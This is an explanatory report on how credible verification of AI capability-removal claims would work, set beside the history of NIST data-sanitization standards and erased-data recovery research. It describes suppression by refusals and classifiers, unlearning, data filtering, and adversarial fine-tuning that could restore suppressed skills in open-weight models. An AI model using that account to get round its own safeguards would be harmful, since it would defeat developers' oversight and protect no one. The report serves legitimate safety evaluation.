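# What a credible standard for verifying capability removal claims would require

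## What AI developers have claimed about removing capabilities

A capability removal claim is a developer's statement that an AI model lacks, or has much less of, a named dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Developers have made roughly this kind of claim since about 2024, first about models of proteins and DNA and then about general-purpose language models. Most of these claims are weaker than they first appear, and judging how much weaker requires some knowledge of what a model consists of and what a developer can do to it.

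### What a model is and who holds it

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. In pretraining, a developer feeds the model trillions of words, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples or graded exercises, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers most questions and declines some.

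A model uses the same weights for many skills, so a developer who wants to remove one, such as virology, cannot look up where it is stored and delete it. This makes removal hard to do and hard to confirm.

Developers usually keep a model's weights and run the model as a service, so users send text to the company's computers and get text back. The company can then screen requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them by further training. Thinking Machines Lab, which has released two such models, states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that this kind of release is irreversible. The developer cannot recall or patch the copies other people hold, and any filter that ran as a separate program on the company's servers is not included with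 the weights. A removal claim therefore matters far more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot fix the released copies if the claim turns out to be wrong.

### Suppression, unlearning and data filtering

The easiest option for a developer is to leave the capability in the model and block its use. It can fine-tune the model to refuse certain requests, and use separate detectors, called classifiers, to stop requests or answers that look dangerous. This is called suppression. The model does not show the capability in normal use, but its weights still hold it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one model under two names. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the public version, Fable 5, has guardrails that stop it from answering certain queries on cybersecurity and biology, and that the company's chatbot passes those queries to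 a different model. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of the safeguards, and is available only to a restricted group of users. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5's refusal to answer a question about pathogens is therefore no evidence about what its weights contain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report released with the model, gives scores on the CyberGym test with the company's safeguards off and on. In each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a model gets a rough description of a known software flaw and has to reproduce it. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of the flaws without safeguards and 1.0% with them. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, went from 73.1% to 7.1%. Someone who saw only the scores with safeguards could easily conclude that these models had almost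 no ability to reproduce software flaws.

In unlearning, the developer edits a trained model's weights to take out chosen knowledge or skills, usually by training it further to perform worse on hazardous material and as well as before on everything else. This is cheaper than repeating pretraining. If unlearning fully succeeds, the weights no longer hold the capability, and restoring it takes about as much work as teaching it from scratch. In this report, "removal" means that outcome. If unlearning only partly succeeds, the capability is more deeply suppressed but not removed, and an ordinary question-and-answer test may not detect the difference. The public statements discussed below do not mention unlearning by name, although one is worded loosely enough to cover it.

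In pretraining data filtering, the developer keeps hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This requires deciding what counts as hazardous, building a classifier to find it among billions of documents, and accepting that the classifier will miss some of it and remove some harmless text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to filter out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the baseline of random guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities.

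That figure describes the part of the score above chance. On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, a hypothetical model that would have scored 40% would drop to 35%. That reduction is real, but the model is still far from one that never learned the subject. Unlike most of the product claims below, the experiment includes a comparison with the same kind of model trained on the unfiltered data.

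### Claims about filtered training data

The plainest claims concern biological models that train on protein or DNA sequences instead of sentences. Their developers worried that an openly released model could help someone design or alter a virus. ESM3-open, for example, is a small open model that generates proteins. Its developers wrote in the model card for *esm3-sm-open-v1* that "data related to viruses has been removed from the training dataset". They also removed some proteins from organisms on the US Department of Agriculture's list of select agents and toxins, and filtered potentially harmful keywords from the component that handles descriptions of protein function.

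Evo 2, a much larger model of DNA, came with a similar exclusion. NVIDIA lists the safety measure as "Viruses of Eukaryotes excluded" in a table of the model's features. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled creatures. Viruses that infect bacteria stayed in the training data. Other descriptions are narrower. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* describes the excluded group as viruses that infect humans. Both descriptions are true, but a reader could learn only from NVIDIA's that viruses of cattle and wheat were also excluded, so the value of such a claim depends on the scope it states.

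Both teams published some evidence that excluding data had an effect. The ESM3 developers reported that leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered performance on virus-related benchmarks. Evo 2's developers reported that their model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. These results show how the released models perform for users who do not modify the weights.

Evo 2 is also a rare case in which outsiders can check the filtering itself. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, the team shared the training data, the training code and the weights. Anyone with the expertise can search the 9.3 trillion letters of genetic sequence for material that should have been removed. ESM3-open's filtering is harder to check because its developers wrote that they had removed "some" proteins of listed organisms. A tester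 who does not know which ones they kept cannot tell a failure of the filter from a deliberate choice.

Even a perfect inspection of the data would show only what went into the model, not whether the capability stayed out. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that some of the capability did not stay out of Evo 2.

OpenAI made the best-known claim about a filtered language model in August 2025, when it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models. It said it had "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* that OpenAI had also downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, which left roughly half of that material in the training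 data.

OpenAI's sentence describes the filtering of training data. The company did not claim that gpt-oss lacked dangerous biological knowledge, and it did not quantify the filter's effect. It did publish a good deal of evidence on a related question, how dangerous the finished model is. The *gpt-oss model card* reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capability. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model adversarially in the biological and cyber domains, to imitate an attacker, and reported that it still fell short of "High" in both.

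METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations about that testing, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. In its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR judged that OpenAI had at least partially addressed all six of the most urgent ones, which included extra checks on a test of laboratory protocols and better-matched biology data for the fine-tuning. This is more outside scrutiny than most of the claims here received, but it covered the method for measuring danger, not the filter. A model can stay below a threshold because the filter worked or because the model is not very strong in the first place. The second explanation is plausible for gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the adversarially fine-tuned version performed worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model that was itself below "High".

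To tell the two explanations apart, a reader would want to compare the released gpt-oss with an unfiltered copy trained in the same way. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models instead. It also gave no figure for how much text the filter removed and little detail on how the filter worked. Anyone can test what gpt-oss does now, because the weights are public, but nobody outside the company can check the training data to see what is missing.

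Anthropic's public statements on its Claude models are even vaguer. The company writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and it repeats this phrase for Opus 4.8, the later Opus 5, and Sonnet 5.5 in that model's entry on its transparency site. Even read alongside the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the phrase does not establish that Claude models never saw the weapons material, because classification can mean sorting out spam. Anthropic also treats both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that they could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. This is a cautious assumption, not a claim that the capabilities were removed.

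### The statement about Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, shortly after restricting access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, and added in parentheses that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". Differentially reducing a capability means lowering it more than others, so that the model loses skill at attacking software but not at writing it.

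Bathgate discussed Anthropic's statement in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*. Bathgate could remember no earlier case of a developer actively trying to hobble one of its own frontier models, and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have toned down the model's cyber abilities. That is stronger than what Anthropic wrote, which was only that it had experimented with reducing them. Anthropic did not claim to have removed any capability. It also did not state whether the experiment worked, how large the reduction was, which method it used, or whether the result would survive an attempt to reverse it.

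Anthropic did publish test scores. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, went through the 232-page system card and picked out these:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Anthropic's announcement points to the gap between the last two columns, but that gap can't show whether the reduction effort worked. Mythos Preview is a stronger model overall, and Anthropic itself called Opus 4.7 "less broadly capable". A weaker model will usually score lower on cyber tests even if nobody tries to reduce its cyber capabilities, just as it will score lower on mathematics. Opus 4.7's published score on CyberGym is 73%. It could have scored 73% without the reduction effort, or it could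 have scored 80% and lost seven points because of it. The gap with Mythos Preview would be the same in either case.

It would help to have a second Opus 4.7, trained identically except for the effort to reduce cyber capabilities. Anthropic could then report how far cyber scores fell and how far everything else fell. The second difference matters because a developer can always lower cyber scores by making the whole model worse. Anthropic may well have run such comparisons internally, since it is hard to see how else it could have experimented with the reduction, but its announcement includes none.

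Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming than the previous model, Opus 4.6, and programming skill tends to carry over to security work, so one might have expected a higher CyberGym score. Instead, the two models' scores differed by a single point. That is consistent with a modest, successful reduction in capability, but also with a different mix of training exercises or with noise. Cybench can't settle the question because both models score close to the top of its scale. The Firefox test, which gives half marks for taking partial control of the browser's JavaScript engine, suggests an increase in capability, since partial successes rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7.

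Even that last number is uncertain. In the system card for Opus 4.8, six weeks later, Anthropic put Opus 4.7 at 35.2% for partial success or better on what appears to be the same test. A new run or a copying error could explain the difference. But when two reports of one unchanged model's score can differ by ten points, small gaps between different models are weak evidence.

An outsider could check only part of this. Ordinary users of Opus 4.7 go through the classifiers, so they see results closer to the 7.1% than to the 73.1%. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted and could then, in principle, rerun the tests. That would give them better estimates of the same score, but they would still have no twin model to compare it with, no description of the method, and no access to the weights.

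### Leaving out the training

In later statements, Anthropic claimed something weaker than a reduction in capability. It wrote that Sonnet 5 is "not a model optimized for cyber capabilities" and attributed whatever cyber skill the model had to general ability. It was more definite when it announced Opus 5 in July 2026. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it said it had "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8.

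Anthropic then reported that the abstention had not prevented cyber capability from rising. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives results for five cyber benchmarks with the safeguards off. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a full working exploit in 52.4% of trials, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Opus 5 achieved 99 complete takeovers, against two for Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributed the rise to general improvements in capability. Mythos 5 still scored higher, with 88.4% on the Firefox test and 132 complete takeovers on ExploitBench. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber tests.

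These are the most informative numbers in any of the cyber claims, and they are evidence against treating "we did not train it on this" as "it cannot do this". A model that gets much better at understanding and repairing complicated software also gets better at breaking it. Outsiders also cannot check what was left out of the training, because only Anthropic knows where it drew the line between programming exercises and cyber tasks, and a good deal of ordinary programming, such as tracking down a memory error, could be counted as either. The remaining gap to Mythos 5 might come from the missing training or from other differences between the two models, and telling which would require scores from a version of Opus 5 that did get the training.

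Thinking Machines Lab was more guarded in its essay of 31 July 2026 on releasing open weights safely. It expressed interest in whether changes to pretraining data or later training could reduce dangerous capabilities "that depend on specialized knowledge", but called this "an active research question rather than an established solution". The qualification about specialized knowledge looks sensible given the Opus 5 results. Knowledge of a particular pathogen may come from a limited set of documents that a developer can leave out of training, whereas skill at exploiting software seems to come from learning to program in general, which no developer wants to leave out.

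The company accordingly made no removal claim for its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It claimed instead that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. It based this on internal tests, early access for four outside organizations (including FAR.AI, which probed for weapons and cyber capabilities), and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case behavior. Since the weights are public, other researchers can repeat such tests and dispute the results. The claim is also relative, so it would hold even if Inkling had considerable dangerous capability, as long as existing open-weight models had about as much.

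## How storage standards came to define erasure

An organization that sells or scraps an old computer claims that the machine no longer holds the sensitive data it once did, much as a developer might claim that a model no longer has a dangerous capability. A buyer can't verify the first claim by switching the machine on, just as a user can't verify the second by chatting with the model. Standards writers call the removal process sanitization and any traces that survive it remanence. Their early rules prescribed a procedure. They took about twenty years to settle on a definition of the result, and roughly another ten to distinguish whether a procedure had finished from whether it had worked.

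### The three-pass wipe

Deleting a file from an ordinary hard drive usually removes only the entry that records where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until the computer writes something else in the same place. Overwriting means deliberately writing meaningless data over the old contents, and each trip across the whole disk is called a pass.

The best-known overwriting instructions are called DoD 5220.22-M, after the number of the US Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (1995), which sets rules for contractors that handle classified information. Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, describes the method as three overwriting passes followed by a verification. *Appendix E* of US Army security rules gives a similar method. The operator writes a random character to every location, then a chosen character, then that character's complement,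 in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. A security officer must then verify the overwrite.

Software companies turned this into a product feature, and their versions departed from the original. *Where did the so-called 7-pass DoD 5220.22-M*, a web page about the origin of the variations, describes one disk tool with six overwriting cycles. In many other products, a "DoD wipe" meant three rounds of all zeros and all ones followed by one more fixed pattern, for seven passes in total. These products more than doubled the overwriting but rarely included verification, the only step that checked whether the overwriting had worked.

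On 28 February 2006 the Department of Defense reissued the manual and cancelled the 1995 edition. According to the timeline in Blancco's *It's time to pass on three-pass methods* (2025), the new edition contained no overwriting instructions, and neither did the federal rule that the manual became in 2021. The department had left the choice of method to the government agencies that supervise contractors.

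All Green Recycling, a disposal company, reports that software vendors still ship a DoD wipe profile and that many corporate and government tenders still ask for it. KillDisk's *US DoD 5220.22-M erase method*, a page from a product manual, documents the passes but states that the method is no longer the official standard. DestructData, another firm in the business, calls the method's spread "more of a marketing phenomenon" than official policy and considers "Approved by DoD" labels misleading. Firms like these have an interest in telling customers that older methods are out of date, but KillDisk said this about a feature of its own product.

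The name "DoD wipe" probably survived because it was easy to put in a contract. A buyer could ask for one without knowing what it did, and a seller could provide one without showing that it worked on the drive in question. Similarly, if an AI developer reported only the name of its unlearning method, its customers couldn't tell from that name what the method did or whether it had worked on the model.

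### From "not easily retrieved" to a level of effort

In September 2006, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for most US federal agencies, published the first version of Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Kissel, Scholl et al., 2006). It defined sanitization as removing data with "reasonable assurance" that nobody could easily retrieve and reconstruct it. This definition is based on the result rather than the number of overwriting passes, but how easily data can be retrieved depends heavily on who is trying to retrieve it.

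NIST's 2006 guide distinguished keyboard attacks, which use ordinary software on a working machine, from laboratory attacks. The forum thread *Multiple HDD writes required to render data irretrievable?* quotes its description of a laboratory attack, in which specially trained people use signal-processing equipment on the medium outside its normal environment. *More on the recoverability of overwritten data* quotes NIST's conclusion that, for standard ATA hard drives made after 2001 and larger than 15 gigabytes, a single overwrite was "adequate to protect the media from both keyboard and laboratory attack".

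*NIST Special Publication 800-88 Revision 1, Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Regenscheid, Feldman and Witte, 2015), published in December 2014, redefined sanitization as making access to the target data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The second and current revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), kept that wording. Under this definition, a claim that a drive is sanitized is incomplete unless it states how much effort the result withstands. The AI companies' statements about filtered data and reduced cyber skills mostly omit that level of effort.

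NIST also became more careful about the single overwrite in 2014. It wrote that one pass with a fixed pattern, such as all zeros, "typically hinders recovery" from magnetic media even when the attacker uses state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. That wording is weaker than "adequate to protect", but it still does not support three or seven passes. Opinion moved away from multiple passes in large part because of what researchers found when they tried to read overwritten disks in laboratories.

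By then the bigger problem was that software can overwrite only the locations a drive exposes to the computer, and many drives hold more than that. Flash memory, used in solid-state drives and phones, wears out with repeated writing, so the drive spreads writes around and keeps spare cells. When software overwrites a file, the drive may put the new data in different cells and leave the old data where it was. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900. The other 124 gigabytes, about 12% of the total, may contain user data that overwriting would miss, whether done once or seven times.

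### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST uses three methods of sanitization. The most detailed recent definitions come from the public draft of the second revision, which NIST released in July 2025 and withdrew when it published the final text that September. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard define the methods as follows:

| Method | What it involves | Attacker it is meant to resist | The medium afterwards |
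|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software commands applied to all storage locations the user can address | Someone using simple, non-invasive recovery techniques through the normal user interface | Usable |
| Purge | Physical or software techniques, often special commands built into the drive | Someone with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable |
| Destroy | Physical destruction, such as melting or incineration | Someone with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Unable to store data |

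Purge and destroy are meant to protect against the same attacker, which the draft describes as a party such as a nation state, but they differ in what happens to the medium. A drive with a bullet hole through it may still have readable areas. Chandramouli and Hibbard count a device as destroyed only if laboratory recovery of the data is infeasible.

Clear is a weaker standard than the word suggests. Some simple phones and office machines offer no way to overwrite their storage, only a factory reset, which may delete only the pointers to the files. Chandramouli and Hibbard still accept this as clear, provided that the interface available to the user doesn't help anyone retrieve the data. Suppression in an AI model is a similarly modest result. The storage standard accepts such results, but only as protection against a weak attacker, and they can't be called a purge.

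### How an organization picks a method

The choice starts with the data, not the device. An organization first rates how much harm disclosure would do, as low, moderate or high. It then asks whether it will reuse the medium and whether the medium will leave its control. In the 2014 revision NIST arranged these questions in a flow chart, which Regenscheid and colleagues reproduce. It leads to these answers:

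| Sensitivity of the data | Reused, stays under control | Reused, leaves control | Not reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | Purge | Clear if it stays, purge if it leaves |
| Moderate | Clear | Purge | Destroy |
| High | Purge | Destroy | Destroy |

Under the chart, a hospital that moves a computer with moderately sensitive records between departments would clear the drive. If it sold the computer, it would purge the drive, because a stranger could then spend as long as they liked trying to recover the records. If the records were highly sensitive, it would destroy the drive before letting it go, even though a purge is also supposed to prevent laboratory recovery. The stricter rule is evidently meant to guard against a purge that goes wrong.

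Control depends on legal arrangements as well as location. Under the 2025 draft, a drive at an outside repair firm is still under the organization's control if the contract specifically protects the confidentiality of the data. The organization loses control of a drive if it exchanges the drive under warranty and will never get it back. By that test, a company controls a model that it runs behind its own service until it releases the weights, when it loses control permanently.

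The chart is a starting point that an organization can depart from. Chandramouli and Hibbard also ask how long the data will remain sensitive, what recovery would cost an attacker, and what sanitization costs the owner. For moderately sensitive data, an owner may decide to clear a drive and accept that someone with enough time, knowledge and skill could retrieve some of it. Chandramouli and Hibbard moved the question of reuse to the start of the chart because destroying a medium that nobody will reuse is often the simplest and cheapest option.

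### Destroying the key instead of the data

Many modern drives generate a secret key, which they use to encrypt everything they store and to decrypt it when reading it back. Cryptographic erase destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. It can take a fraction of a second on a drive that would need hours to overwrite, and it may be the only option for cloud storage, where the customer has no physical access to the disks.

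NIST classes cryptographic erase as a purge technique, even though the encrypted data remains on the device. The definition of purge is based on how much effort it would take to recover the data, and one can estimate that effort for encryption. It depends on the weaker of the key and the encryption algorithm. According to BitRaser, another erasure vendor, NIST's final 2025 text requires a security strength of at least 128 bits. An attacker guessing a 128-bit key would face about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a language model with a suppressed skill, so testers have to attack the model and measure how long it takes to recover the skill.

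The estimate holds only under the conditions that Chandramouli and Hibbard set out in the draft. The drive must have encrypted the sensitive data before storing it. If someone switched encryption on later, unencrypted copies may remain in areas that the drive no longer uses, and destroying the key leaves them readable. An organization that doesn't know the drive's history should not rely on cryptographic erase to purge it.

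The owner must also destroy every copy of the key. A copy stored in a backup or held by a third party for safekeeping could unlock the whole drive years later. Many drives encrypt the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key. Destroying the wrapping key is acceptable if that second layer of encryption is also strong enough. The user has to know where the drive keeps its keys and which command erases them. US federal agencies must also use encryption modules that have passed a government validation program. The new version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) clarifies when organizations may use keys managed outside the device, according to the agency's announcement of the final text.

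Cryptographic erase can also sanitize part of a drive. If a data center gives each customer's partition its own key, it can destroy one customer's key and leave everyone else's data intact. Chandramouli and Hibbard still prefer sanitizing the whole device wherever possible, because it is hard to be sure that the sensitive data never spilled outside its partition. This raises a difficulty for capability removal, because a developer who wants a model to lose virology and keep the rest of biology is always attempting a partial sanitization, and a model has no partitions.

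### Checking a wiped drive

An overwritten drive is fairly easy to inspect because the inspector knows what it should contain. In the 2014 revision, NIST preferred a full check, in which the inspector reads every accessible location and confirms that it holds the expected value. An inspector without time for that could check a sample instead.

Under NIST's sampling rules, the inspector divided the drive into at least 1,000 equal sections and read two randomly placed, non-overlapping stretches in each. Each stretch had to cover at least 5% of its section, so the inspector read at least 10% of the drive, including its first and last locations. NIST also asked for a second check on at least 20% of the drives an organization had sanitized, using a tool from a different developer. Regenscheid and colleagues added that, if possible, the people who took the samples should not be the people who did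 the wiping.

On a one-terabyte drive, each section would be a gigabyte and each stretch 50 megabytes. The inspector would find old data in hundreds of sections if the wiping tool had stopped halfway, but would have only about a one in ten chance of finding a single small file that the tool had missed. The sample is therefore good evidence that the tool ran across the whole drive, but rather poor evidence that nothing remains. Even a full read through the normal interface can't reveal data in cells that the interface doesn't expose.

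Cryptographic erase makes inspection harder still. The stored bits look random both before and after the erase, so there is no expected value to compare them with. Regenscheid and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that verifying the technique has worked may be difficult. Owners have to base their confidence on how the drive handles its keys, which they usually can't see.

### The 2025 revision

The 2014 revision used the term "verification" for all of this checking. Regenscheid and colleagues wrote that its goal was to ensure "that the target data was effectively sanitized". Ten years later, Chandramouli and Hibbard used exactly the same words for a different step, which they called validation, and narrowed the scope of verification.

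The draft of NIST 800-88 Rev. 2 defines sanitization verification as inspecting the outcome of a technique to see whether it completed successfully. For a software wipe, this means checking the tool's completion status, any errors, and the drive's health. Sanitization validation means deciding whether the target data is actually inaccessible, given how sensitive it is. The organization either approves the result and records it on a certificate of sanitization, or rejects it and tries another technique or a stronger method. Connolly reports in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for Blancco, that the final text keeps the two steps separate.

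The draft gives several examples of operations that would pass verification but fail validation. A technician could run a degausser, a machine that erases magnetic media with a strong magnetic field, on a solid-state drive. The machine would complete its cycle normally, but flash memory doesn't store data magnetically, so the data would probably survive. A shredder could work perfectly but cut an optical disc into fragments 50% larger than the organization allows. An overwrite could finish without an error on a drive with spare capacity but leave a substantial amount of user data unchanged.

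Something similar could happen with a language model. A developer's training logs could show that an unlearning run finished and that the model's scores on the target questions fell as planned. That would be verification, and a statement that presents it as validation is likely to mislead even if the logs are completely accurate.

Chandramouli and Hibbard also dropped most of the 2014 inspection rules. Under their draft, elaborate sampling of a drive's contents after a clear or purge is unnecessary unless the organization explicitly requires it. One argument for the change is that sampling can't reach hidden cells and reveals little about an encrypted drive. But the change also removes a check that an outsider could make without the manufacturer's help. An organization that follows the draft can approve a wipe based on a status message, the choice of technique, and the qualifications of the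 person who ran it, without reading back any of the storage.

In another large change, NIST replaced its details on techniques and tools, except those for cryptographic erase, with a recommendation that organizations comply with IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard they approve. IEEE, an international engineering association, published the 2883 standard in 2022 to deal with newer, denser drives. In the draft's change log, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that they removed the appendices on particular media to help the document last longer. The history of the DoD wipe suggests they were right to worry, because instructions for a 1995 hard disk become outdated as drives and laboratories change, while a definition such as "infeasible using state-of-the-art laboratory techniques" can stay the same.

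Someone still has to revise the erasure instructions. Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a vendor's blog post, reports that IEEE 2883 no longer accepts shredding as a destruction method. The draft is only slightly more lenient. It advises against shredding for anything above the lowest security categories, because smaller fragments now hold more data. Returna adds that IEEE published a companion guide to choosing methods in January 2025 and is working on another document for virtual and cloud storage.

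### Whether the drive does what its maker promises

Built-in sanitize commands can reach areas of a drive that ordinary overwriting can't, but the owner has to trust the manufacturer's claim that they do. Regenscheid and colleagues mentioned this in 2015. In its announcement of the final 2025 text, NIST lists trust in the vendor's implementation, for both clear and purge, among the important revisions.

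In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard write that it may be "difficult or impossible for users to know for sure" how a device carries out a sanitize command. Two drives can accept commands with the same name and do different things. They therefore encourage buyers to ask manufacturers which commands a drive supports, which areas each command leaves untouched, how long each command should take, and what results any validation testing produced.

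For cryptographic erase, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* also lists ten things a manufacturer should disclose, including how the drive generates its keys, which areas it leaves unencrypted, whether anyone can export a key, and how the drive handles errors. It provides a sample disclosure for a fictional Acme hard drive. According to the sample, the drive keeps its device logs after an erase. If the drive finds a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that location, continues the erase, and reports success if everything else went well.

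A buyer who saw only the success message could not tell whether a readable copy of the key remained in the damaged spot. With Acme's statement, the buyer would at least know to ask, and could decide to incinerate the drive instead if it held very sensitive data.

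## What happened when researchers tried to recover erased data

The Acme drive is fictional, but researchers have been trying to recover erased data from real drives since the 1990s. Their results suggest that owners made two opposite mistakes. Many feared that a laboratory could read old data underneath an overwrite, although nobody has publicly shown this on a modern magnetic drive. Owners also trusted built-in erase commands that no independent party had tested, and on at least one drive the command reported success but left all the data in place.

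### Why an overwrite might leave traces

Much of the fear that erased data can be recovered goes back to Gutmann's 1996 conference paper, *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*. It set out a physical theory of remanence, the traces of old data that remain on a magnetic disk. A disk stores bits as tiny magnetized areas on its surface. When the drive writes a new bit, it changes most of an area but not all of it, partly because the write head never returns to exactly the same position.

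In Gutmann's simple example, writing a one over a zero produces a signal closer to 0.95 than to 1, while writing a one over an earlier one produces a signal closer to 1.05. The drive's electronics read both as a one. But someone with a good digital oscilloscope could record the raw signal, calculate the signal that the new data alone should produce, and subtract it, which would leave a faint version of the old data.

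More of the old data might survive at the edges of a track, where the write head had strayed to one side. A magnetic force microscope, which moves a sharp magnetic tip across the surface, can image those edges. Gutmann estimated that a reasonably capable home-built instrument would cost about $1,400 and take two to ten minutes per image. On this theory, every track holds "an image of everything ever written to it", with older layers fainter than newer ones.

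Gutmann designed the 35-pass overwrite to address this. Drives encode a user's bits before recording them, so that the magnetic changes are neither too close together nor too far apart. Gutmann wanted to write slowly alternating signals, because these penetrate deepest into the magnetic material, but the bits that produce such a signal depend on the encoding. He worked out 22 patterns that covered the three main encodings of the time, repeated five of them for the oldest and least dense drives, and added four passes of random data at each end, for a total of 35. Each drive uses only one encoding, so no drive needed all 35 passes.

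Gutmann recommended overwriting the newest drives of 1996, which used a more complicated encoding called PRML, with random data only. Many readers missed this. In an epilogue he added later, he complained that people treated the 35 passes as "a kind of voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits" and said the full sequence was pointless for any drive. In a 2009 email, *Re: Destroying confidential information from database*, he wrote that he had tried to make the paper forward-looking but hadn't realized people would skip that part and "just religiously quote the same old stuff fifteen years later".

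### What laboratories had actually read

Daniel Feenberg of the National Bureau of Economic Research spent an afternoon in a Harvard library checking Gutmann's references, and reported the results in *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* (2003, revised until 2013). Two of the references contained pictures of overwritten bits, one showing six bits and the other eight, and neither picture was completely legible. The researchers who made the pictures were trying to improve disk heads, and none of the references Feenberg could find described anyone recovering a file. Gutmann had also written that intelligence agencies had a lot of expertise in reading old layers, but he gave no source.

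Feenberg also objected to the physics. The microscope images don't show which layer was written first, so data written before the target interferes with recovery as much as data written after it. The bits that Gutmann expected to get within minutes were pixels in an image of the surface, not bits of a file. Feenberg cites an estimate by Charles Sobey that scanning one platter would take more than a year and produce tens of terabytes of images. Feenberg adds that nobody has recovered a single speech sound from the erased 18 minutes of President Nixon's Watergate tape, although the tape stored data about a million times less densely than a disk drive.

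In *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2008), Wright, Kleiman and Sundhar measured how often overwritten bits could be recovered. They wrote known data to drives, overwrote it, and used a magnetic force microscope to guess each earlier bit. They could guess a bit correctly 92% of the time on a pristine drive of an older type, but only 56% of the time on a drive that had been in normal use, where chance alone would give 50%.

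Those figures are for one bit, and a useful piece of data contains many. If each guess is independent and has probability *p* of being right, the chance of getting *n* bits in a row right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. A byte, which can hold one letter, has eight bits. For the used drive, the chance of reading it correctly is 0.56⁸, or just under 1%. The same calculation for longer strings gives:

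| Data to recover | Used drive (56% per bit) | Pristine older drive (92% per bit) | Tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 56% | 92% | 50% |
| 1 byte (8 bits) | 0.97% | 51% | 0.39% |
| 4 letters (32 bits) | about 1 in 114 million | 6.9% | about 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 16-letter password (128 bits) | about 6 × 10⁻³³ | about 1 in 43,000 | about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |

The calculation slightly understates what an attacker could recover, because someone who knew the data was English text could correct some wrong bits from context. That could help a lot at 92% accuracy per bit, but it would help very little at 56%, where each reading contains almost no information. Feenberg judged from the 2008 results that an attacker might recover an occasional word out of thousands, but that most of the apparently recovered words would be spurious.

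Feenberg may still have gone too far in calling the whole idea an urban legend. The practitioner Paul Sanderson wrote on a forensics forum that a project he worked on between 1994 and about 1998 did recover data from a 650-megabyte drive. He gave no error rates, but Gutmann was writing about drives of that age. Sanderson doubted that the techniques would work on later drives, which pack their data much more tightly, and said he would be comfortable with one pass of zeros.

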